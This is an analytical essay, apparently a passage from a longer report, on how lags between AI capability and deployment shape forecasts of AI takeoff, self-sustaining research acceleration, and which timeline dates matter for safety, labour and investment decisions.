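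In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan listed the main "speed limits" between a new AI ability and its economic effect in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*: building products, changing how organisations work, and dealing with regulation. They also expect diffusion to be slow in safety-critical areas. They think AI will transform the economy over decades.

A long deployment lag delays change but does not by itself make it more gradual. If every AI system took exactly 20 years to come into use, the progress of the 2020s would reach the economy in the 2040s at its original pace. Change becomes more gradual only if the lag grows over time, varies a lot between firms and tasks, or slows the growth of AI ability.

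Safety requirements could make the lag between ability and deployment grow as AI improves. Firms can let AI draft letters almost immediately, but a hospital that wants it to choose treatments needs trials, approvals and insurance. If AI becomes able to do low-risk work first, each new ability will take longer to deploy than the last. But only part of the economy is safety-critical, and a system that can do that work may also be much better at the remaining office work, which has fewer such requirements.

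Variation between firms and tasks also supports the case for gradual deployment. A telephone company's auditors, a hospital's regulator and a two-person design studio will not all approve a system at the same time. Because of such differences, even an AI system that works like a remote employee would probably take several years to spread, though that is still far less than several decades.

The third possibility is the most important for the pace of AI progress. In *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's account with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely in isolation. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, research and real-world use reinforce each other. Developers learn from customers what their systems get wrong and use that to improve the next ones. Slow deployment slows *C* itself if each advance has to wait until the last one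 is widely deployed, but not if a company can make the next advance using only its own staff, chips and tests.

Whether slow deployment makes takeoff slower or more sudden may depend on the ability. An AI company can test in its own offices whether a program runs faster, but it can learn much less there about how a telephone company decides which customers deserve a refund.

### What Davidson's model counts

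Tom Davidson's model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of the work and AI that can do all of it. In the version published by Open Philanthropy, the percentages refer to cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines the end point as AI that can "readily" perform 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and it allows several systems to share the work.

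The word "readily" allows for some integration. Davidson counts a task if a firm could profitably get AI to do it with less than a year of engineering and workflow changes. System A needs 30 months of integration, so by Davidson's test it would not count as able to do the telephone company's billing, although by this report's definition it has the ability from month 0. Davidson's markers therefore lie between ability and use.

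The definition limits how long the work would take, but not how long firms wait before starting it. A firm might watch its competitors for three years before starting a ten-month project. The next table assumes that AI reaches the 20% marker in year 0 and the 100% marker in year 3. The lags are invented and include both the waiting and the work.

| Lag at the 20% marker | Lag at the 100% marker | 20% in use | 100% in use | Time between them |
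|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 years |
| 2 years | 5 years | Year 2 | Year 8 | 6 years |
| 3 years | 1 year | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 year |
| 5 years | 1 year | Year 4 | Year 4 | None |

The second row resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and the last is an extreme version of Aschenbrenner's jump. All four rows are compatible with Davidson's prediction of three years, because it is about what AI could readily do.

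*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the framework, distinguishes *capabilities takeoff speed*, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from *impact takeoff speed*, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. Impact is much easier to see than capability. If world output is about $100 trillion a year and half of it pays for labour, AI that did 20% of cognitive work would be worth up to $10 trillion a year, which would be obvious to everyone. If AI could do that work but wasn't yet used for it, the ability might show up only in tests.

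The two speeds also affect each other. In the framework, better AI automates more tasks, which increases its economic impact and attracts investment that pays for better AI. Slow deployment weakens this loop, so it can delay the 100% marker as well as the economic effects.

### Two takeoffs with different lags

Aschenbrenner accepted that regulation or the choices societies make might slow AI's spread through medicine and law. He didn't think this would hold back AI itself, because it is enough for AI to automate AI research, and the rest of the economy can follow later.

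Research at AI companies depends on the lag before their own staff use new AI systems, which can be short. Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely after 24 hours of checks. But heavy use of agents took months to spread among OpenAI's researchers.

Suppose time horizons double every four months, and an AI company takes two months to put a new system to work in its own research, while other firms take 24 months to start using it. The company's researchers then use systems with about 70% of the longest horizon available, while other firms use systems with a sixty-fourth of it. Now suppose AI speeds up the research and the doubling time falls to two months. The company's researchers start to benefit from the faster progress after two months. Other firms see no speedup for 24 months, and by then the longest horizon available is about 4,000 times that of the systems they are using.

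The external lag stays at two years throughout, so the economy's takeoff is no steeper than the company's, only two years later. But AI now progresses far more in two years than it did before, so a law or retraining scheme designed for the systems in common use would be much further out of date.

The economy could also stay calm because AI has improved mainly at the work that speeds up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. AI needs only the narrow abilities to speed up AI research. For example, it could do so by becoming extremely good at writing fast, easily tested programs, without getting much better at dealing with a telephone company's customers.

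If the economy is calm because firms have been slow to deploy AI, they already have access to systems that could do much more of their work, and a surge may follow. If it is calm because AI has improved only narrowly, it stays calm until broad abilities catch up. Output and employment figures look the same in both cases. Tests such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are more informative because they show whether ability is growing outside software. Scores on that index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which suggests that recent progress has not been purely narrow.

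### Is the research feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors show why this doesn't follow automatically. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, or a shortage of something AI can't provide, such as chips, may limit research.

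They ask the more modest question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers, the computing power and the other outside inputs all stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It doesn't require AI to do all the research. Conversely, companies may keep employing people for research that AI could do just as well, because AI spreads slowly inside companies too or because rules require human involvement.

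The central loop has three links. Better AI adds to research effort, more effort produces more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same ability with less training computation. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The factor *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% increase in research effort. The 6.5 comes from past models and means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

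Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. The condition then requires *u* to be at least 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A rate of 15% per point would have produced about a ninefold gain.

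A one-point improvement makes research 9% more productive, which makes algorithms 9% more efficient and adds about 0.6 points. Those 0.6 points add about 0.35 more, and the gains keep shrinking until the total levels off at about 2.4 points. If a one-point improvement made research 15% more productive, each point would add roughly another full point, and the gains would not shrink.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and labour is only one input to research. If the true gain was twofold, *u* was about 4%. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think *u* has been rising. If productivity rose by 50% over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent value would be about 13%, not far below the threshold.

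The threshold is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the 9% estimate would already exceed it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. The evidence so far leans against a self-sustaining acceleration, but the gap between the estimate and the threshold is smaller than the uncertainty.

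An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would become only twice as efficient, which is worth about 4.5 points on the index. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect them where results are easy to check. To outside observers, the start of a growth spurt would look much like the start of a lasting acceleration.

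Fast progress is therefore a poor sign of whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows this with a reproduction number like the one used for infectious diseases. When the number is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. The number can rise above 1 before anyone sees AI research accelerate. Research can also progress quickly while the number is still below 1, for other reasons such as a large purchase of chips.

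### What a calm economy does to warning and revenue

People who judge AI by its economic effects currently see little change. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about the labour market. Output growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable.

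These figures fit the view that AI is a normal technology, but they would look the same in the first two years of the example with the 24-month external lag. They are good evidence of how much people use AI but provide little evidence about research inside AI companies. A government that waited for unemployment to rise before preparing would start late by at least the length of the deployment lag.

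Some social effects of AI appear only when many people use a system, so people can't detect them early. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of AI companions, whose spread surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted did not happen. If firms and households adopt very capable systems late and all at once, they will have less time to respond when such effects appear.

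Misuse can arrive much sooner because, as Kapoor and Narayanan note, attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal breaking into the telephone company doesn't need its auditors' approval, so the lag may be weeks for attacks and years for billing. Security incidents are therefore likely to show what AI can do before employment figures change. Thompson worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons because AI can bring risks that even its developers don't know about, which he thinks justifies government limits on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's defences than rely mainly on keeping the technology out of attackers' hands.

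Slow deployment also affects funding for AI progress. When customers use AI more, developers earn more and can buy more chips, which leads to better models. Cunningham and colleagues left this loop out of their main calculation, partly because it works more slowly than the research loop, but they warn that even minor obstacles to deployment would slow growth in revenue and computing power. Public opposition can also limit computing power more directly. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 data centre projects in the United States were cancelled after local protests.

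So far, investors have protected developers from much of the effect of slow deployment. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investment funds most of their spending, and that investment depends on what investors expect AI to earn later. Suppose a developer spends $30 billion a year on computing, with $10 billion coming from customers and $20 billion from investors. If slow deployment halves its revenue and investors don't react, it can still spend $25 billion. With computing power doubling every seven months, roughly the recent worldwide pace, that sets it back by about two months. If investors respond by halving their contribution too, the setback is seven months.

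The loss may be smaller for research than for the business as a whole, because a developer with disappointing sales but patient investors could build its next model with the chips its customers don't need.

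## How do forecasts change when they are about use instead of ability?

A forecast about use has a later date than a forecast about the ability to do the same work. It is usually less certain too, because the forecaster also has to estimate the deployment lag. Published dates for very capable AI range from 2027 to 2116, both because forecasters disagree about AI and because they are predicting different events. Some forecasts come true as soon as AI systems could do the work, and others only once a company relies on AI or customers pay for it.

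### What has to happen for each forecast to come true

Daniel Kokotajlo now makes forecasts with Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. One of their main milestones is the *automated coder*, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A system can meet this definition even if the company dismisses no one and employs more engineers than ever.

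Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Halstead put the chance of reaching the milestone at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The August forecasts assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they would not be proved wrong if an automated coder arrived late because a government had slowed progress.

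The group's simplest calculation uses *uplift*, the number of times faster that software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. If uplift is *u* today and *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, uplift reaches a target *v* after

D × log₂((v − 1)/(u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is 2, that *D* is five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, AI would reach that milestone 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028. If uplift was only 1.04 in August, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, it would take 44 months, until spring 2030. So the forecast depends heavily on how useful AI already is. Uplift can also rise without a new model if engineers get better at using the old one, so the milestone depends partly on how the company uses AI.

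On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines three milestones by imagining a sector that loses either its people or its AI systems. AI systems reach *adequacy* when they could make some progress without people, however slowly. Farm machines have never reached it, because crops would fail without human labor. AI systems reach *parity* when losing them would slow the sector more than losing the people. They reach *supremacy* when the sector would do better without people, as in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse.

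Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of progress a month. If it would make 5 units without people and 60 without AI, its AI systems are adequate but have not reached parity. If it would make 45 without people and 40 without AI, they have reached parity. They reach supremacy only if the company would make more than 100 units without people.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. In early 2026 she thought AI systems might already be adequate at research, and if they weren't, she expected them to be within a couple of years. Adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it. She expected parity about two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year.

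In the Redwood Research essay on massive software tasks, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028. In his version, parity is the point at which dismissing everyone who works on AI research would slow progress as much as going back to the AI of 2020. He gave about a 26% chance of full automation, the point at which dismissing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%, up from his earlier estimate of around 15%. His forecasts allow for ordinary regulation but mostly not for an aggressive government effort to slow AI down.

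Full automation is a purer test of ability than parity, because it depends only on what AI systems could do without people. Parity also depends on how much the company relies on AI. Suppose a company would make 45 units of progress without people. If its engineers still write much of their own code, it might make 50 units without AI, so it has not reached parity. If it has reorganised its work around the same AI systems, it might make only 30 units without them, so it has reached parity.

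The conditions attached to a forecast can also change what its date means. Suppose an expert thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, has a 60% chance of arriving this century, and that the median year is 2060 if it does. The expert then gives AGI only a 30% chance of arriving by 2060, half of the 60%.

Company accounts can settle some forecasts about use. In July, Wiblin (2026) said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Revenue shows that customers pay for AI, but not that AI has taken over anyone's work. A company that spends $1 million on coding agents adds the same amount to AI companies' revenue whether it keeps its programmers or dismisses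 them.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Latest date found | Condition | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | The leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than AI for coding | Kokotajlo's median is around mid-2028; Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | Internal use |
| Research adequacy (Cotra) | AI research could continue at some pace without people | Within a couple of years of early 2026 | Not specified | Ability |
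| Research parity (Cotra) | Losing AI would slow AI research more than losing people | Median of early 2030 | Not specified | Internal use |
| Production parity (Cotra) | The same, for chips, power and the rest of AI's supply chain | Median of mid-2032 | Not specified | Wide use in those industries |
| Research parity (Greenblatt) | Losing all research staff would do less harm than returning to the AI of 2020 | 30% by the end of 2028; median of early 2031 | No aggressive government slowdown | Internal use |
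| Full research automation (Greenblatt) | Losing all research staff would slow progress by about 5% | About 26% by the end of 2028 | No aggressive government slowdown | Ability |
| Revenue (Wiblin) | OpenAI and Anthropic earn more than $200 billion a year at the current monthly rate | End of 2026 | Recent growth continues | Wide use |

Ability forecasts can be hard to settle when nobody has much reason to use the ability. In January 2026 Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests by the end of the year. By August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she couldn't tell whether AI could do this yet. Every component seemed to exist, but setting up an agent to do it might cost more than anyone wants to spend on a children's party. She was confident that AI could not yet organise a wedding for 100 guests, because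 someone could make money from that and she would have heard about it. So lack of use is good evidence that AI lacks an ability only where using AI would clearly be profitable.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that outsiders may have to wait to judge some ability forecasts if developers don't release their strongest systems quickly.

### Do difficulties add a few years or multiply the wait?

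In the 2023 dialogue that Habryka published, forecasters estimated how long it would be until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13, and that of Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, was 40. Erdil separately estimated a delay of up to a decade before people widely used even perfect digital copies of a worker.

Adding a five-year deployment lag to the three medians gives rough use forecasts of 9, 18 and 45 years. The lag more than doubles Kokotajlo's wait but lengthens Erdil's by only an eighth, so people who expect very capable AI soon have the most reason to estimate the lag carefully. Another participant thought Erdil's delay was more plausible for digital copies than for AI, because developers could more easily extend AI beyond human level.

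The forecasters also disagreed about how to allow for unforeseen difficulties. Kokotajlo would add about three years to the forecast wait, while the other two would multiply it. The choice hardly matters for a short wait, since adding three years to a 4-year wait gives 7 years and doubling it gives 8. For a 13-year wait, the results are 16 and 26 years.

Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps and forget what can go wrong at each one. He thought forecasts that extend a trend avoid this mistake. For example, nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips, just because projects tend to overrun. His own shortest scenario did rest on imagined steps. He could easily picture very capable AI by 2025, so he doubled the wait to allow for delays, which gave 2027.

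One of the others replied that adding a fixed number of years is a bad method unless the field gives a specific reason to. Cotra pointed out that almost any uncertainty pushes a four-year forecast later, because there is so little room for it to come true earlier. She also knew of many more large, difficult changes to society that had taken 20 years than had taken four.

By Kokotajlo's reasoning, a forecaster should multiply the planned deployment time even if the date for ability needs no such correction. A telephone company's plan for a new billing program, for example, is a series of imagined steps with no long trend to check it against. Suppose the trend implies the ability is three years away and the company plans two years for deployment. Adding the two gives a forecast of five years until use. Doubling only the deployment time gives seven years, and doubling both gives ten.

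The argument is still unsettled. Kokotajlo's four-year forecast ends in 2027, and his median even for an automated coder is now around mid-2028, so his forecast looks too early. But Erdil has shortened his own forecast, cutting his median wait for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30 in a later comment under the dialogue. In 2023 he had also imagined that an AI company might earn around $30 billion a year after ten years. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, less than three years later.

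A similar dispute continues over when AI could maintain itself without people, which would require robots, factories and power as well as software. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thought this more likely than not within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about robotics and self-driving cars, gave a median of 50 years. He had repeatedly seen physical technologies take longer than expected, partly because they need so much capital. Such practical barriers matter more for automating a telephone exchange than for writing a billing program.

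### Erdil's estimate from revenue

In a 2025 essay, Erdil estimated that full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance that it would happen within 10. In 2023, he had estimated that AI would be *able* to replace remote workers in 40 years. The 2025 estimate relies on what customers pay, so it is closer to a forecast about use. If Erdil meant the difference literally, his estimate for the ability has fallen from 40 years to less than 20, because the ability must come before full automation.

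His calculation goes as follows.

1. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. That makes about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Other countries have fewer remote jobs, so Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion.
3. He then estimates when AI revenue will reach that amount. He uses the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies and to large technology firms, and publishes its accounts every quarter. If the revenue keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it takes seven to eight years.
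4. He expects growth to slow. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by a fairly steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years. His preferred path lies in between, with the growth rate falling by around 30% at each doubling.

On the preferred path, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the sixth takes almost six years. Erdil's precedent is the revenue of internet companies, which doubled about ten times in the 1990s but at most twice more after 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

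He reached a similar date by estimating computing power. He calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He thought AI would initially need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced. This gives the 20-year figure some extra support, though any estimate of the brain's computing power is very rough.

A commenter on the essay objected that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI, not the work that AI does. Companies buy chips partly because they expect future demand, and they use many of them to train models. Nvidia's revenue could therefore rise long before automation does. It could also collapse if investors lost patience, even if customers were using AI more than ever.

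The $20 trillion threshold is also questionable because it assumes that customers would pay AI companies roughly what they now pay workers. If AI did all remote work and competition cut the cost to a tenth of what it is now, revenue could level off at $2 trillion. Revenue could also pass $20 trillion without full automation if AI did a lot of work that nobody does today.

The forecast date depends much more on the assumed growth rate than on the revenue threshold. Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had recently grown at a rate of 85-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from $47 billion to $20 trillion by autumn 2027, which is hard to believe. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts that the leading company's growth will slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, revenue would reach $20 trillion in autumn 2029, and at threefold growth, in late 2031. Halving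 the threshold to $10 trillion would bring the threefold date forward by only about eight months.

Kokotajlo disagrees with Erdil mainly about AI speeding up its own research. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, progress in algorithms would become ten times as fast without much more computing power. He thought research involves too much messy work, and too many experiments that need chips, for software alone to produce such a jump. If he is wrong, past revenue growth is a poor guide, because customers would start paying for the new abilities only after the research had sped up.

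### Turning an ability forecast into a use forecast

Subtracting the median date for ability from the median date for use can give a badly wrong estimate of the deployment lag. Suppose the ability is equally likely to arrive in 2, 3 or 10 years, and the lag is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 years. The median wait for the ability is then 3 years, and the median lag is 2. The nine equally likely totals are 3, 4, 4, 5, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 19 years, so the median wait for use is 11 years. Subtracting 3 from 11 gives a lag of 8 years, four times the true median.

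Redwood Research gives a real example of the same effect. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, his median gap between the two is only about 1.75 years.

A 2023 survey of AI academics put AGI in 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), but the 69 years between those dates are not a reliable estimate of the deployment lag. The academics' answers also changed a lot depending on how the question was asked, and a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that they had not thought carefully about why automating all jobs should take so much longer than doing all tasks.

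A sounder method combines the whole range of dates for ability with the whole range of lags. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that AI has the ability by year *t*, and let *q*(*k*) be the chance that the lag is *k* years. If the lag doesn't depend on when the ability arrives, the chance of use by year *t* is

P(t) = Σ q(k) × F(t − k)

where the sum covers all possible lags. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of being able to replace billing programs by 2031, a 40% chance by 2029, and no chance by 2024. The lag is 1 year with a chance of 50%, 3 years with a chance of 30%, and 8 years with a chance of 20%. For AI to be in routine use by 2032, the ability must arrive by 2031 if the lag is 1 year, by 2029 if it is 3, and by 2024 if it is 8. The chance of use by 2032 is then

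0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.42

or 42%.

A forecast of use must start from an unconditional forecast of ability. Halstead's 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 assumes that only technical difficulty slows progress. If there is also a one-in-four chance of a slowdown for other reasons that is long enough to rule out that date, the unconditional chance is 45%.

The lag may also depend on when the ability arrives. If AI takes longer to become capable, firms have more time to prepare, and the system that arrives may be easier to deploy. But Greenblatt expects early milestones to go with short gaps, because both happen when AI is progressing fast. The table shows how much this could matter. The three lags have overall chances of 50%, 30% and 20% in every row, but each row distributes them differently across arrival dates.

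| Assumption | In use by 2032 if the ability arrives by 2029 | In use by 2032 if it arrives in 2030 or 2031 | Overall chance of use by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lag doesn't depend on the arrival date | 80% | 50% | 42% |
| Later arrival goes with shorter lags | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Earlier arrival goes with shorter lags | 95% | 50% | 48% |

A better system may come into use before the first capable one, as in the earlier example of systems A and B. If the first system arrives in 2029 and takes eight years to put into use, the company starts using it in 2037. But if a successor arrives in 2031 and takes only one year, the company is using AI by 2032. If this happened whenever a system available by 2029 had an eight-year lag, the 42% would rise to 50%. Forecasters should therefore add a lag to each successive system's arrival date and take the earliest result.

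### Which date matters for which decision?

For safety preparation, the most important date is when AI companies start to rely on AI for their own research, which may come well before customers can buy the same systems. The median forecast is a poor deadline for this preparation because the chance of an earlier date can be substantial. Greenblatt's median for research parity is early 2031, but he gives it a 30% chance by the end of 2028. By his figures, safeguards planned for 2031 would have a 30% chance of being more than two years late.

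Labour policy depends on when AI comes into wide use, and that date differs between occupations. A government that needs four years to set up a retraining scheme must start in 2028 to be ready in 2032. In the example above, AI has at most a 40% chance of being able to do the work by then, so if the government waits for a demonstration, the scheme could come too late. It could start with preparations that would be useful even if automation came slowly, and expand the scheme once firms started to use AI for the work.

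Investors need to know when customers will pay. Wiblin put AI companies' and cloud providers' capital spending at roughly $600 billion in 2026, and thought the new data centres would have to bring in about that much revenue every year to earn a good return. Some AI chips stay in use for six to eight years, so an investor who is right that AI will soon be able to do months of work could still lose money if customers take ten years to hand that work over. Revenue could be high enough without full automation, though, if programmers and other workers paid enough for AI that helped them.

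A student who wants to maintain billing programs should care most about when employers in that field will use AI for such work. Some employers may hire fewer beginners before they dismiss experienced staff, so the student may be affected before such use becomes routine. A student who wants to work on AI safety has more reason to look at forecasts of AI research. The forum user who reposted Erdil's essay argued that long timelines make slow research programmes more worthwhile. A theoretical programme that needs 15 years could finish in time if Erdil's 20-year median is right, but it would be far too late if AI reaches research parity in 2030.
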